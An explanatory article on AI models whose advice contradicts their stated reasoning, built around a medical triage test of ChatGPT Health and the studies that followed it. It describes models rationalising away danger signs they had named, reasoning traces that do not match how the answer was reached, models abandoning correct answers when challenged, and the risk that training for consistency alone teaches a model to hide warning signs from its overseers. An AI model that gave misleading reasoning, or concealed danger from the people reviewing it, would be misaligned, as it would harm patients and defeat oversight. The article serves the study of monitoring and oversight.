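# When an AI model's recommendation contradicts its reasoning: self-correction compared with external rule-based checks

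## What the contradiction is and what repairs have been proposed

A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, sometimes describes a danger correctly and then gives advice that ignores it. Some proposed repairs would change the model, or the way people prompt it, so that its advice follows from its reasoning. Others would leave the model as it is and add a separate program that uses fixed rules to compare the model's reasoning with its advice and refers mismatches to a person.

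One example comes from medical triage, the sorting of patients by how soon they need care. In January 2026 a team from the Mount Sinai health system tested ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's health service for consumers, on written patient cases. The supplement to *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (2026) quotes part of the answer to a fictional 23-year-old woman with type 1 diabetes, who reported thirst, frequent urination and mild nausea and gave her blood results. The explanation described the pattern as "most consistent with early or mild diabetic ketoacidosis", a build-up of acids in the blood that hospitals treat as an emergency. It also noted that she was alert and keeping sips of fluid down, and the answer recommended seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. The study's reference standard for this case was to go to the emergency department immediately.

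The explanation names ketoacidosis, qualifies the diagnosis, and lists some reassuring signs, but it doesn't include advice to go to hospital. One could therefore object that it doesn't contradict the recommendation. The two conflict only if a reader adds the premise, found in medical guidelines, that ketoacidosis needs emergency treatment even in a patient who still looks fairly well. Somebody has to write that premise into any program meant to detect the conflict.

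### How one answer comes to contain both

Many current models first write a *reasoning trace*, working text that is often partly or wholly hidden from the user. *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (2026) describes the usual layout, in which special markers enclose the trace and the final answer follows. The answer may include a *visible explanation*, a justification that may not match the trace. The answer ends in a *recommendation*, the advice, label or action that a user or another program acts on. "Stated reasoning" refers to both the trace and the explanation where the difference does not matter. A *contradiction* occurs when the stated reasoning supports one recommendation and the model gives another.

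The prompt in the Mount Sinai test required an explanation of at most 150 words, then a single letter from A (monitor at home) to D (emergency department), then a confidence percentage. According to the study log, the service ran a "thinking" version of GPT-5 mini, so a hidden reasoning trace presumably came before the explanation. The word "ketoacidosis" appears in the visible explanations printed in the supplement.

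A single procedure generates every part. The model takes the text so far, computes a probability for each possible next token (a word or a piece of one), picks a token, appends it and starts again. Write *x* for the user's message, *r* for the stated reasoning and *y* for the recommendation. The probability of a whole answer is then

P(r, y | x) = P(r | x) × P(y | x, r).

A contradiction arises in the last factor. The model computes its recommendation from text that includes the reasoning, and training has made recommendations that follow from the reasoning more probable, but nothing sets the probability of a conflicting one to zero. Suppose, with invented numbers, that after an explanation naming ketoacidosis the model gives letter D a probability of 70% and letter C (a doctor within 24 to 48 hours) 30%. If it samples in proportion to these probabilities, about three in ten answers will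 advise waiting. The last factor also depends on the user's message *x*, so a remark in the message can change the letter directly, without affecting the explanation.

The contradiction can have a mundane cause. *TrAC* (2026), a paper on estimating whether a model's answer is right, gives an example from school algebra. The reasoning trace reduces an equation to x − 2 = 8, so x is 10, but the model answers 8. Because 8 already appears in the trace as an intermediate result, the model may generate it with high probability, and a check of the model's confidence in its answer may then miss the error. The paper's method appends "The final answer is" to the trace and has the model complete the sentence. In the example, the model then answers 10.

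Training can also make these contradictions more common. *Answer-Consistent Chain-of-thought Reinforcement Learning For Multi-modal Large Langauge Models* (2025) reports that models which take both images and text contradicted their own reasoning more often after training with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that compares several sampled answers to the same question and reinforces the better-scoring ones. This is roughly what one would expect when the score depends only on the final answer. The paper measures consistency as the share of test answers that a second model judges consistent with their reasoning, so that model's mistakes affect the figure.

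### Why agreement is not correctness

That consistency measure does not depend on whether anything in the answer is true. Whether the reasoning is right is a separate question from whether the recommendation agrees with it. We call the reasoning right if it supports the recommendation that the reference standard calls for.

| | Recommendation agrees with reasoning | Recommendation disagrees with reasoning |
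|---|---|---|
| **Reasoning right** | Right advice. Ketoacidosis named, emergency department advised. | Wrong advice. Ketoacidosis named, a wait of 24 to 48 hours advised. |
| **Reasoning wrong** | Wrong advice. Severe asthma played down, a wait of 24 to 48 hours advised. | Advice right by luck, or wrong in some other way. Severe asthma played down, emergency department advised. |

The two entries that recommend waiting are real answers from the Mount Sinai test, and the other two are made up to fill the table. The asthma patient was 36 and had been wheezing for twelve hours despite using a rescue inhaler four times. Blood oxygen was low, carbon dioxide was raised, and peak flow, a measure of how hard a person can breathe out, was 320 litres a minute against a personal best of 520. The supplement's notes treat that combination as impending respiratory failure. In one answer, the explanation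 was that the attack "doesn't appear immediately life-threatening" because the patient could still speak in full sentences and was not using the accessory muscles of breathing. That explanation supports the answer's recommendation to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours.

The diabetic patient and the asthmatic patient received the same letter, but both should have gone to the emergency department. Both answers are *under-triage*, advice to seek less urgent care than the reference standard calls for. A program that compares the explanation with the letter could detect the error in the diabetes answer, where the two conflict. It would miss the error in the asthma answer, because the explanation itself is wrong and the letter is broadly consistent with it.

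The asthma case has nonetheless become the standard example of a contradiction. Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage*, the institution's own account of the study, describes an asthma case in which ChatGPT Health told the patient to wait, even though its explanation had picked out early signs of respiratory failure. The five asthma excerpts in the supplement are more equivocal. One calls the condition "unstable" and in need of prompt treatment, in the same sentence that says the patient is "not currently in obvious respiratory failure". Careful readers could disagree about whether this explanation contradicts the advice or is merely wrong, depending on which phrase they give more weight, and that makes the question hard to settle with a fixed rule.

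*Beg to Differ* (2025), a study of reasoning in different languages, uses a similar table but sorts its rows by whether the answer is correct, which suits researchers who have an answer key. A program that checks live advice has no key, so it cannot identify the row in either table. It can only try to identify the column, by comparing the reasoning with the recommendation. This comparison doesn't require knowing the right answer for the patient, but it misses wrong answers that agree with their reasoning. If ten answers in a hundred are wrong, and six of those ten agree with their own bad reasoning, a flawless comparison catches four.

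The bottom row may contain more than a few cases. The newsletter AI-Rx describes a Mayo Clinic study in which GPT-4 made a reasoning error in 23% of its interpretations of real cancer notes. Most of these errors were confirmation bias and anchoring (giving too much weight to one early piece of information), which were also the errors most closely tied to recommendations that departed from guidelines. GPT-4 is now several generations old, so the percentage should not be applied to current models. If the advice followed from the biased reading, comparing it with the reasoning would tend to miss the error.

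Agreement between the reasoning and the recommendation does not show that the reasoning is sound either. *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, gives the example of a model that computes the side of a right triangle correctly but credits the step to a "Cosine Square Theorem" that does not exist. It also describes answer-driven rationalization, in which a model settles on an answer and then produces reasoning to fit it. Whether stated reasoning is *faithful*, meaning that it reflects what determined the recommendation, is a separate experimental question. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found that the point at which a model had internally committed to an answer matched the point at which the answer appeared in its text on only 61.9% of steps on average.

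### Four repairs

The simplest repair is to prompt the model again after it answers, asking it to reread its reasoning and revise the recommendation if the two conflict. Researchers call this *intrinsic self-correction* when the model gets no outside information. This method needs no access to the model's internals and no list of dangerous conditions. In principle it could correct both the asthma answer and the diabetes answer, because the model may revise its reasoning too. The worry is that the same model does the checking, with the same training and the same patient message, so whatever led it to play down the asthma is still present.

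Developers can instead train the model so that its recommendations follow from its reasoning. One way is to supervise the intermediate steps as well as the final answer. Another is to use process reward models, which score a partly finished chain of reasoning for soundness and progress, so that training can reinforce the better chains. *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* reports that existing attempts to make reasoning faithful often work only in restricted settings, fail to carry over to other tasks, or trade faithfulness against performance. The table shows another problem with rewarding agreement alone, which is that a model can make its explanation and letter agree by changing either one. If training teaches it to stop mentioning ketoacidosis when it advises waiting, its consistency score rises, but the patient is no safer and the one visible sign of the problem is gone.

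Researchers with access to a model's internals have a third option, which is to change its activations, the numbers its layers compute as they process a text. Suppose a researcher finds a direction *v* in the activations that is associated with urgent danger. While the model runs, the researcher replaces an activation *h* with *h* + α*v*, where α sets the size of the change, and leaves the trained weights untouched. This makes most sense if the model represents the danger internally but that representation has too little effect on the letter. If the model has misjudged the case throughout, there may be no correct signal to amplify. A hospital that uses a model through an ordinary web service usually cannot try this.

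The remaining repair leaves the model alone and adds an external check. A *deterministic validator* is a program of fixed rules, separate from the model, that always gives the same verdict on the same input. A second language model acting as judge is also an external check, but it does not meet this definition if it can give different verdicts on the same text.

A validator can contain two sorts of rule. A *comparison rule* checks the recommendation against the stated reasoning. For example, if the explanation names ketoacidosis, the rule flags any letter other than D. An *input rule* ignores the reasoning and checks the recommendation against the facts of the case. For example, if the patient has type 1 diabetes and a blood ketone level above some limit, the rule flags any letter other than D. An input rule can therefore catch the asthma answer, given suitable limits for carbon dioxide and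 peak flow. But somebody has to choose the limits. The diabetic patient's ketone reading was 2.8 millimoles per litre, so a limit of 2.5 would flag her case and a limit of 3.0 would not. Input rules also need the relevant facts, and half of the Mount Sinai cases gave symptoms and history without any laboratory values, so a ketone rule could not be applied to them.

A flag leads to *escalation*, in which the system holds back or replaces the recommendation and passes the case to a person or to a safer default. For triage, the obvious default is the emergency department. If a validator flags too readily, sending cases to that default causes *over-triage*, advice to seek more urgent care than the reference standard calls for. Sending them to a human reviewer wastes the reviewer's time.

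For some problems, the model can use program-aided language modelling, which the same survey covers. It writes its reasoning as short programs, and the results of running them become the inputs to the next step. A final answer computed this way always follows from the reasoning before it, though the program may be wrong. The survey reports gains in accuracy on mathematics and data processing. A triage explanation in ordinary prose cannot be run as a program.

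### The rule that Jones proposed

Nate B. Jones, who comments on AI in a daily programme and a newsletter, discussed the Mount Sinai study on 18 March 2026 in *ChatGPT Health Identified Respiratory Failure. Then It Said Wait*. Jones (2026) argued that a model's reasoning and its final output are semi-independent processes, and that the resulting mismatch affects all AI agent systems (programs in which a model takes actions as well as giving answers). He proposed deterministic rules that compare the reasoning with the output. A published summary of the episode gives the form of the rule as "if reasoning contains X flag but output says standard risk, escalate".

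The comparison rule is one of four layers. The others are human handling of unusual cases until an agent has earned more autonomy; a continuing review, tuned to produce false alarms rather than misses, that samples both passed and flagged runs; and stress tests that rerun a scenario with one or more circumstances changed. Reviewing passed runs matters because an answer whose bad advice agrees with its bad reasoning always passes the comparison rule, so only someone who checks passed answers will find it.

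Jones's claim about all agent systems goes well beyond the evidence from a test of one consumer health product. The summary refers to reasoning traces, as does Alex (2026), in *A Single Sentence from a Family Member Shifted an AI Diagnosis 12x*, a digest of the newsletter version, but the texts in the study's supplement are explanations that the prompt asked for and the user could read. A rule for visible explanations is easier to deploy because any customer has the text, while a rule for hidden traces requires the supplier to release them.

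The proposal is also in tension with research cited in the same episode. The episode cites Oxford researchers who regard a model's written reasoning as a fundamentally unreliable account of how it reached its decision, but the proposed safety rule relies on that reasoning. The two positions are partly compatible, because an explanation that mentions ketoacidosis is a good reason to have a person look at the case, whether or not the word played any part in producing the letter. But if the reasoning is unreliable, an explanation that mentions no danger is weak evidence that there is none, so the rule is more useful for flagging cases than for ruling out danger.

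The proposal does not specify how to extract "X flag" from a paragraph of prose in a form that a fixed rule can test. A search for the words "respiratory failure" would also match the asthma explanations that state it is absent. A second model that read the text and set the flag would handle negation better, but the verdict would then depend on that model's reading, and only the final rule check would be deterministic. According to Personal Learnings' *Nate's Newsletter*, an index of Jones's issues, he was himself recommending a separate "judge" around the acting model by May 2026, arguing that prompting cannot get one model to pursue a task and police it at once.

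## The ChatGPT Health triage test and its replication

Jones took his rule from the Mount Sinai test, so the case for the rule depends partly on what that test measured. Ashwin Ramaswamy and his colleagues wrote 30 clinical scenarios across 21 fields of medicine. Each scenario had two versions, one with only symptoms and history and one that added findings such as laboratory values and vital signs, which made 60 written cases, or vignettes. The team varied four details in every vignette, with two settings for each: the patient's race, the patient's sex, an obstacle to getting care such as poor insurance, and a remark that might bias the answer, such as a friend's view that it was nothing serious. This gave 16 variants of each vignette and 960 prompts in all. Five team members entered the prompts on ChatGPT Health's ordinary web page between 9 and 11 January 2026, each in a new conversation,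 and kept the first answer.

Three physicians on the team used published guidelines to choose the correct letter for each vignette. They accepted a single letter for half the vignettes, the "clear cases", and either of two neighbouring letters for the rest, the "edge cases". Their agreement was high, with a kappa of 0.90 (kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect).

The prompt set the order of the explanation, letter and confidence figure. It also told ChatGPT Health to use only the information in the message and to pick a letter even if it would normally ask a question first. The team confirmed in the peer review file for *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* that they used this template throughout and tried no other wording.

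### Where the 52% comes from

On the clear cases, the service did well in the middle of the scale and badly at both ends. It chose the right letter in 93.0% of answers for patients who should see a doctor within weeks and 76.9% for those who should see one within 24 to 48 hours, but in 35.2% for patients who could stay at home and 48.4% for emergencies. It under-triaged the other 51.6% of emergencies, always by choosing letter C, and news reports mostly quoted that figure.

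The headline rate comes from 33 failures in 64 answers, which covered only two diagnoses, asthma and diabetic ketoacidosis. Each diagnosis had two vignettes with 16 variants each. ChatGPT Health failed in 28 of the 32 asthma answers (88%) and five of the 32 ketoacidosis answers (16%), so the headline rate depends heavily on which diagnoses the team tested.

After a reviewer objected to the small number of emergencies, the team tested four textbook ones: stroke, anaphylaxis (a severe allergic reaction), bacterial meningitis and aortic dissection (a tear in the wall of the body's largest artery). The service advised the emergency department in all 128 answers. Pooling the six diagnoses gives 33 failures in 192 answers, or about one in six. This isn't a better estimate of how often the service fails in real use, because the six diagnoses weren't chosen to match the emergencies people bring to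 a chatbot. The team ran the textbook cases on 27 January, more than two weeks after the main test, and acknowledged that OpenAI might have changed the model in between.

The same reviewer pointed out that 960 prompts overstate the size of the test if the variants hardly alter the answers. This seems right, since sixteen near-copies of one asthma patient show how consistently the service answers for that patient but little about how it answers for others. The team thinks the service recognises classic presentations but fails when the urgency depends on how the illness will develop. That fits the results, but the comparison is between two diagnoses and four, which could differ in many other ways, and the team said that other conditions of this kind remain untested.

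The service also over-triaged cases that needed only home care. In 83 of 128 answers to these cases (64.8%), it advised seeing a doctor, usually within weeks, and it never advised going to the emergency department. Missing information explains much of this over-triage. For a young man with a sore throat, the service advised staying at home in all 16 variants that included a negative strep test, but over-triaged 13 of the 16 that left the test out. A repair that made all advice more urgent would therefore worsen an error that is already common.

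### The biasing remarks and the confidence figures

The remarks about friends and family had a significant effect only in the edge cases, where the letter differed from the vignette's baseline answer in 8 of 240 answers without a remark (3.3%) and 32 of 240 with one (13.3%). *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* reports an odds ratio of 11.7 (95% confidence interval 3.7 to 36.6), from a statistical model that allows for differences between vignettes. The odds of a shift are the number of answers that shifted divided by the number that did not, and the raw counts give an odds ratio of only about 4.5. The share of shifted answers rose fourfold, not twelvefold as a reader might infer from the "12x" in the title of Alex's digest.

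The direction of the shifts is also less alarming than the odds ratio. Of the 40 shifts, 21 were towards less urgent care, and 30 of the 32 that occurred with a remark present stayed within the range the physicians had accepted. Among clear cases that needed a doctor within two days or sooner, under-triage was slightly rarer with a remark than without one (15 of 112 answers against 20), but chance could easily produce this difference. Race, sex and obstacles to care had no significant effect, though the confidence intervals are too wide to rule out an important one.

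The anchoring result doesn't show whether a rule that compares the explanation with the triage letter would catch these shifts, because the team counted letters and did not report whether the explanations changed with them. If a friend's reassurance made both less urgent, the rule would find nothing wrong.

The confidence figures would not have helped identify the wrong answers either. They averaged 79.3% for right answers and 76.1% for wrong ones, and confidence no longer predicted accuracy once the team compared answers to the same vignette. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) reports a similar result for psychiatric cases, where 95.6% of the available confidence ratings were "high", including those for all 23 answers that under-triaged an emergency. A system that escalated only the answers in which a chatbot expressed doubt would have missed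 all 23.

### What the explanations contradicted

Ramaswamy's team saw only the visible explanations, so the test leaves open whether any hidden reasoning trace agreed with them or with the letters.

Mount Sinai told the press that the tool often recognised dangerous findings in its explanations and still reassured the patient. In the fullest quotation on asthma, which is in the study's main text, the tool described the raised carbon dioxide as "an early sign you're not ventilating well", added that the findings "don't prove immediate respiratory failure", and noted that the patient was "still speaking in full sentences". The team says the tool identified the warning sign and then rationalised it away. If so, the explanation had already reached a mild conclusion before the tool gave its triage letter, and letter C follows from that conclusion rather than contradicting it, though the judgment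 may be bad.

The five asthma excerpts in the supplement to *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, which the team chose as representative, follow the same pattern. All five mention that the patient can speak in full sentences and is not using the accessory muscles of breathing. Three call for prompt evaluation, which is roughly what letter C offers. Only the one that calls the attack "unstable" fits poorly with a wait of up to two days. The heise online article *ChatGPT Health* matches these excerpts more closely than the hospital's own account does. It describes a system that sometimes recognised the critical symptoms but often misjudged their importance.

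The ketoacidosis case provides better examples of a contradiction. The service under-triaged the patient in five variants of the case, and the supplement has an excerpt from each. Four of the five excerpts name ketoacidosis. In one of those four, the service tells the patient to seek emergency care sooner if she develops persistent vomiting, although she already needed emergency care under the reference standard.

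All five failures occurred in the version with laboratory results. When the same patient reported only symptoms and history, the service advised the emergency department in all 16 variants. The extra data may have given reasons for reassurance, since the excerpts cite normal potassium, normal creatinine and stable vital signs. But the numbers are small, and in asthma the service failed slightly less often with measurements (13 of 16) than without them (15 of 16).

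On this evidence, the number of plain contradictions behind the headline rate is closer to five than to 33, and those five are contradictions only if ketoacidosis is always an emergency. A validator given that premise could catch them. Most of the asthma answers contain very little that a rule comparing the reasoning with the recommendation could detect.

The study's design can't support the team's claim that the explanations "revealed the failure mechanism". The explanation comes before the letter and may well influence it, but the model may also have chosen C in its hidden trace and then written an explanation to fit. Testing this would require changing the explanation and checking whether the letter changes, or at least changing the prompt. The web page allowed only prompt changes, and the team used a single template.

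### The same cases in other formats

In *Evaluation format, not model capability, drives triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Magrabi and Coiera (2026) of Macquarie University in Sydney did vary the prompt. They could not access ChatGPT Health in Australia, so they tested general-purpose models through APIs. They began with five models from early 2026 and 17 scenarios that language models had generated under a physician's direction.

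They ran an ablation, an experiment that removes one element at a time to see which one matters. They gave each model the same asthma case 25 times requiring it to choose a letter and 25 times letting it answer in prose. When required to choose a letter, GPT-5.2 advised emergency care in 4 of 25 answers, Gemini 3 Flash in 6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro in none. In prose, all three advised it in all 25. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6 advised emergency care every time in both formats. In a smaller run, no other instruction in the template had a comparable effect, including the bans on outside knowledge and on questions and the 150-word limit.

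The letter requirement alone does not explain why three of the models chose the wrong answer, because its effect depended on how the researchers described the patient. When they cut the case down to a short message that a patient might type, each of the five models chose the emergency letter in all five runs. GPT-5.2 also chose it in all 16 variants of Mount Sinai's own symptoms-only asthma prompt, which also requires a letter. One model, asked for a letter both times, chose the emergency letter in 16% of runs with one description of an asthma attack and 100% with another.

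The same set of runs produced a larger anchoring effect than any in the original study. On Mount Sinai's symptoms-only ketoacidosis prompt, Claude Opus 4.6 advised emergency care in all eight variants without a biasing remark, but in only one of the eight that included such a remark. ChatGPT Health had shown no significant anchoring effect in clear cases like this one. The result comes from one model and 16 answers, but it is a reason not to assume that biasing remarks matter only in borderline cases.

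A later version of the paper adds a second study, which uses the original 60 vignettes in their reference variants. The researchers gave each vignette to six models, twice in each of the main formats. One format used Mount Sinai's exact prompt. For two others, the researchers rewrote each vignette as a message in a patient's own words, keeping the facts the same, and a physician checked the result. One of these two formats asked for a free-text answer, and the other asked for a single letter with no explanation.

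The table shows how many answers advised going to the emergency department. The first column of results covers all 16 variants in the original test, and the other three come from Fraile Navarro and colleagues. Two language models judged the free-text answers, and a cell has two numbers where their counts differed.

| Vignette | ChatGPT Health, original prompt | Six models, exact prompt | Six models, patient wording, free text | Six models, patient wording, forced letter |
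|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ketoacidosis, with laboratory values | 11 of 16 | 12 of 12 | 12 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| Ketoacidosis, symptoms only | 16 of 16 | 12 of 12 | 3 or 6 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| Asthma, with measurements | 3 of 16 | 12 of 12 | 7 or 8 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| Asthma, symptoms only | 1 of 16 | 4 of 12 | 0 of 12 | 2 of 12 |
| **Emergency under-triage** | 51.6% | 16.7% | 50.0% | 20.8% |

The rate in the free-text column is close to the original headline rate, but for a different reason. The judges scored every answer they placed below the emergency level as C. For the ketoacidosis patient without laboratory values, the models wrote that this looked like ketoacidosis and told the patient to check glucose and ketones now, to be seen today, and to go to the emergency department if the readings were high or no meter was at hand. The judges recorded a C because they were told to score the main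 recommendation and ignore the conditions. When the researchers asked the models to answer the same message by choosing a letter, the models chose D in all 12 runs.

Part of the problem is that the scale has no letter for same-day care. C means within 24 to 48 hours and D means now, so same-day advice has to be rated as more or less urgent than it is. This also affects a rule that compares the explanation with the letter. If the model recommends same-day care in its explanation but chooses C, the rule would find a real conflict, but one that may come mostly from the scale rather than the model's judgment.

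### What the researchers withdrew

The first version of the paper made a much stronger claim, as its title suggests. In the first study, patient-style messages with free answers raised accuracy across all 17 scenarios from 63.6% to 70.1%, and the researchers argued that Mount Sinai's exam-like format had itself caused failures. In the second study, accuracy on the 60 vignettes fell from 81.8% with the exact prompt to 78.7% with patient-style messages and free answers. When the model had to answer those same messages with a letter, accuracy was 84.4%, the highest of the three.

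Fraile Navarro and colleagues therefore withdrew the general claim that natural conversation rescues triage, and narrowed the title and conclusions. They now say their design shows that measured accuracy depends on format, but not that the failures come from format rather than ability. The model gives its free answer and its letter in separate responses, so the advice itself may have changed between them. Two judges also assess the free answers but not the letters. In related work on open-weight models (models whose internal numbers anyone can download), they place the format effect at the point where the model answers, after it has read the case.

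The replication is weaker evidence about contradictions than it first appears, because the responses are separate. A model that recommends hospital in one conversation and picks C in another is inconsistent across conversations, but neither answer necessarily contradicts itself. When the researchers required a single letter in reply to patient-style messages, they also forbade an explanation, so there was none to compare with the letter.

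The researchers point out that the six models can be fairly compared only with ChatGPT Health's answers to the reference variants. In those answers, ChatGPT Health under-triaged one of four emergency vignettes. Four answers are too few to rank it against the six models, so the replication also does not show that they are safer.

In a small extension, the team preceded the patient-style messages with a longer instruction to reason as a frontline clinician and to separate how serious a condition might be from how soon the patient must be seen. This fix is in the prompt, so it applies before the model answers. With it, GPT-5.3 Instant reached 90.0% accuracy and GPT-5.4 reached 88.3%, the highest in the paper. Extended reasoning did not help the Claude models. Opus 4.6 scored 86.7% without it and 81.7% with it, a difference of three vignettes in a single run.

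### Doubts about the right answer

A physician who worked on the second study read a sample of the models' answers, weighted towards difficult cases, and rated 20 of 23 as safe. The physician also reassessed 15 contested cases and chose a level of care within Mount Sinai's accepted range less than half the time. In particular, the physician did not agree that the asthma patient must go to the emergency department.

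This matters for the headline failure rate because 28 of the 33 failures are asthma answers. However, three physicians and two asthma guidelines support the reference label, and the dissent comes from one physician who reviewed a small sample that the researchers had picked for difficulty. Mount Sinai also bases its justification on the patient's measurements, and the emergency label is hard to dismiss for the version that includes them.

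For the symptoms-only version, the Mount Sinai team removed the measurements but kept the label, so the service had to reach the same letter without the facts that justified it. That vignette accounts for 15 of the 33 failures. Without it, the emergency under-triage rate would be 18 of 48, or 37.5%, which is still high but again comes from very few patients. If C is a defensible answer for someone who reports only the symptoms, then an explanation such as "not clearly life-threatening right now" followed by C is neither a contradiction nor an error.

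### OpenAI's response and later tests

OpenAI welcomed independent research but rejected this study's design. Its spokesperson Brianna Bower told Healthcare Brew (2026) that the study was "a misleading reflection of [ChatGPT Health's] performance in real-world scenarios". According to Medical Economics, the company argued that ChatGPT Health is for conversations in which patients answer follow-up questions, not for a triage verdict on a single prompt. OpenAI also told Pulse that it continuously updates the model.

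The replication partly supports the point about conversation. Of 720 free-text answers, 60% made the advice depend on information the model had not been given, such as a glucose reading, and 37% included a direct question to the patient. Mount Sinai's prompt forbade this. But neither study included patient replies, so there is no evidence that they would have improved the advice. Fraile Navarro and colleagues call a test with scripted patient replies the most important experiment missing from this research, including their own study.

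Digital Health Insights reports that Ramaswamy's team at Mount Sinai acknowledged the multi-turn design and replied that their vignettes were clear and standardised. They argue that if the service misses half the emergencies in clear descriptions, it is unlikely to do better with the incomplete ones that real patients write. The Macquarie group disputes this. Real patients omit details and describe symptoms wrongly, which should make triage less accurate, but they can also answer questions, which should improve it, and nobody knows which effect is larger. In their replies to reviewers, the Mount Sinai team conceded that the direction and size of the difference would need direct testing.

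So the rate in real use is unknown. Estimating it would require a sample of real conversations, a clinician's judgment of each, and data on how often people bring emergencies to the service. The number of users is also unclear. According to Mount Sinai's announcement, about 40 million people were using the tool daily within weeks of its release, but eWeek's *Would ChatGPT Health Recognize Your Medical Emergency?* reports that OpenAI described its availability as still limited. These accounts are easiest to reconcile if the 40 million are people who ask ChatGPT about health in general.

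A test of this kind can establish that the mismatch occurs in a product that people use. Five times in three days, ChatGPT Health advised a patient with ketoacidosis to wait, and at least four of those times the explanation named the condition. The Macquarie experiments could not have shown this. The six models in their second study recommended the emergency department for the same patient, with the same laboratory values, in every format. The difference could come from the smaller model behind the service, OpenAI's hidden instructions to it, the variants that the Macquarie group did not rerun, or chance. An outsider who can only type into the web page has no good way to tell which.

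Mount Sinai tested a version that is no longer current. OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026) announced a rollout to US users on 23 July, with the option to connect medical records and Apple Health data. No later triage test of the product itself has been found. The closest study is *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, a blinded comparison of general-purpose models on patients' respiratory questions. Of 50 high-risk cases, ChatGPT-5.5 under-triaged 4, Gemini 3.5 Flash under-triaged 8 and Grok 4.1 under-triaged 11.

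That comparison also scored whether each answer recognised all the warning signs, which allows a rough check for the mismatch that Mount Sinai reported. ChatGPT-5.5 recognised every sign in 44 of the 50 high-risk cases but gave an acceptable triage level in only 42. So at least two answers recognised every sign but gave a wrong triage level or none. By the same subtraction, each of the other two models gave at least three such answers.

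## Experiments in which a model is asked to check its own answer

When a chatbot gives a contradictory answer, a developer can ask it to review the answer and add nothing else. The developer can also point to the error, for example the step from a diagnosis of ketoacidosis to letter C, or supply outside information. That information could be a guideline that sends patients with ketoacidosis to hospital or, for a model that writes software, the result of running the code. Only the request for a review with nothing added tests intrinsic self-correction, and some early gains that researchers credited to self-correction came from outside information.

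### Review with no new information

In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023), Huang, Chen and colleagues at Google DeepMind returned to three sets of questions on which earlier papers had reported large gains from self-correction. GSM8K contains school maths word problems, CommonSenseQA contains multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge, and HotpotQA contains questions that take several steps to answer. The model answered a question, reviewed its answer and wrote feedback, then used the feedback to answer again. It could review and answer again up to twice.

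The table gives accuracy in per cent. For the last column, the researchers used the answer key to stop the reviews as soon as the model had the right answer.

| Model | Questions | First answer | After two reviews | Reviews stopped by answer key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | GSM8K | 75.9 | 74.7 | 84.3 |
| GPT-3.5 | CommonSenseQA | 75.8 | 41.8 | 89.7 |
| GPT-3.5 | HotpotQA | 26.0 | 25.0 | 29.0 |
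| GPT-4 | GSM8K | 95.5 | 89.0 | 97.5 |
| GPT-4 | CommonSenseQA | 82.0 | 80.0 | 85.5 |
| GPT-4 | HotpotQA | 49.0 | 43.0 | 59.0 |
| GPT-4-Turbo | GSM8K | 91.5 | 90.0 | not tested |
| GPT-4-Turbo | CommonSenseQA | 84.0 | 83.0 | not tested |
| Llama 2 (70B) | GSM8K | 62.0 | 36.5 | not tested |
| Llama 2 (70B) | CommonSenseQA | 64.0 | 36.5 | not tested |

Every model did worse after reviewing its answers. Some of the drops amount to only a few questions, because every model except GPT-3.5 answered just 200 questions from each of the two larger sets. GPT-4-Turbo got three fewer GSM8K questions right, which could be chance, but Llama 2's drop is too large to be chance.

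A little algebra shows why the answer key makes such a difference. Let *a* be the share of answers that are right before the review, *f* the share of wrong answers that the review fixes, and *b* the share of right answers that it spoils. Accuracy after the review is then

a(1 − b) + (1 − a)f.

If the review stops once the answer key shows the model is right, *b*, the share of right answers it spoils, is zero. Accuracy then cannot fall, and on multiple-choice questions even blind guesses at the remaining options would raise it. Without the key, the review raises accuracy only if (1 − *a*)*f* is larger than *ab*, where *a* is the model's initial accuracy and *f* is the share of wrong answers it fixes. The more accurate the model is at the start, the larger *f* must be relative to *b*. GPT-4 started at 95.5% on GSM8K, so *f* would have to be more than 21 times *b*. ChatGPT Health was usually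 wrong about Mount Sinai's asthma patient, so almost any change would have been an improvement, but a chatbot that reviews all its answers also reviews the ones that are already right.

GPT-3.5 kept its first answer to 74.7% of the maths problems. When it changed an answer, the change was more often from right to wrong than from wrong to right. Huang and colleagues conclude that the models could not judge whether their own reasoning was correct. They tried three wordings of the request to check the answer, and even with the best one, GPT-4-Turbo scored half a point lower on GSM8K than it had with its first answers.

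Huang's team found two other flaws in the earlier evidence. One paper tested a writing task with constraints and gave fuller instructions in the review prompt than in the original prompt. When Huang's team moved those instructions to the original prompt, the first answers scored 81.8 and the reviewed answers scored 75.1. Other researchers had several copies of a model debate an answer, which produces more responses than a single attempt. With nine responses, debate scored 83.0% on GSM8K, while a majority vote among nine separate answers scored 88.2%.

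A model may change its answer when challenged, even if the challenge gives it no reason to. In *Are You Sure?*, Laban, Murakhovs'ka and colleagues (2023) gave ten models seven classification tasks and questioned every answer, right or wrong. The models changed 46% of their answers, and accuracy fell by 17 points on average. "Are you sure?" led to a change in 27% of conversations, while the more doubtful "I don't think so, are you sure?" led to a change in 57%, with nearly three times the loss of accuracy.

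A change of answer is still some evidence of a mistake, even if the new answer is no better, because all ten models changed their wrong answers more often than their right ones. GPT-4 changed 30% of its wrong answers and 10% of its right ones. A developer could escalate the cases in which the model changes its answer and discard the new answer. At GPT-4's average accuracy on these tasks (88%), this would catch about three in ten errors, and roughly seven in ten of the escalated answers would have been right to begin with. This is a poor way to detect errors, but it does less damage than letting the model overwrite its answers.

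### Finding an error and repairing it

A model can fail to correct its answer because it does not find the mistake, or because it finds the mistake but cannot fix it. Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023), in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, tested the two abilities separately. They collected 2,186 reasoning traces that Google's PaLM 2 had written for five puzzle-like tasks, such as sorting words alphabetically or keeping track of objects that people swap. For four of the tasks, human annotators with no special expertise marked the first faulty step in each trace, and they agreed almost perfectly.

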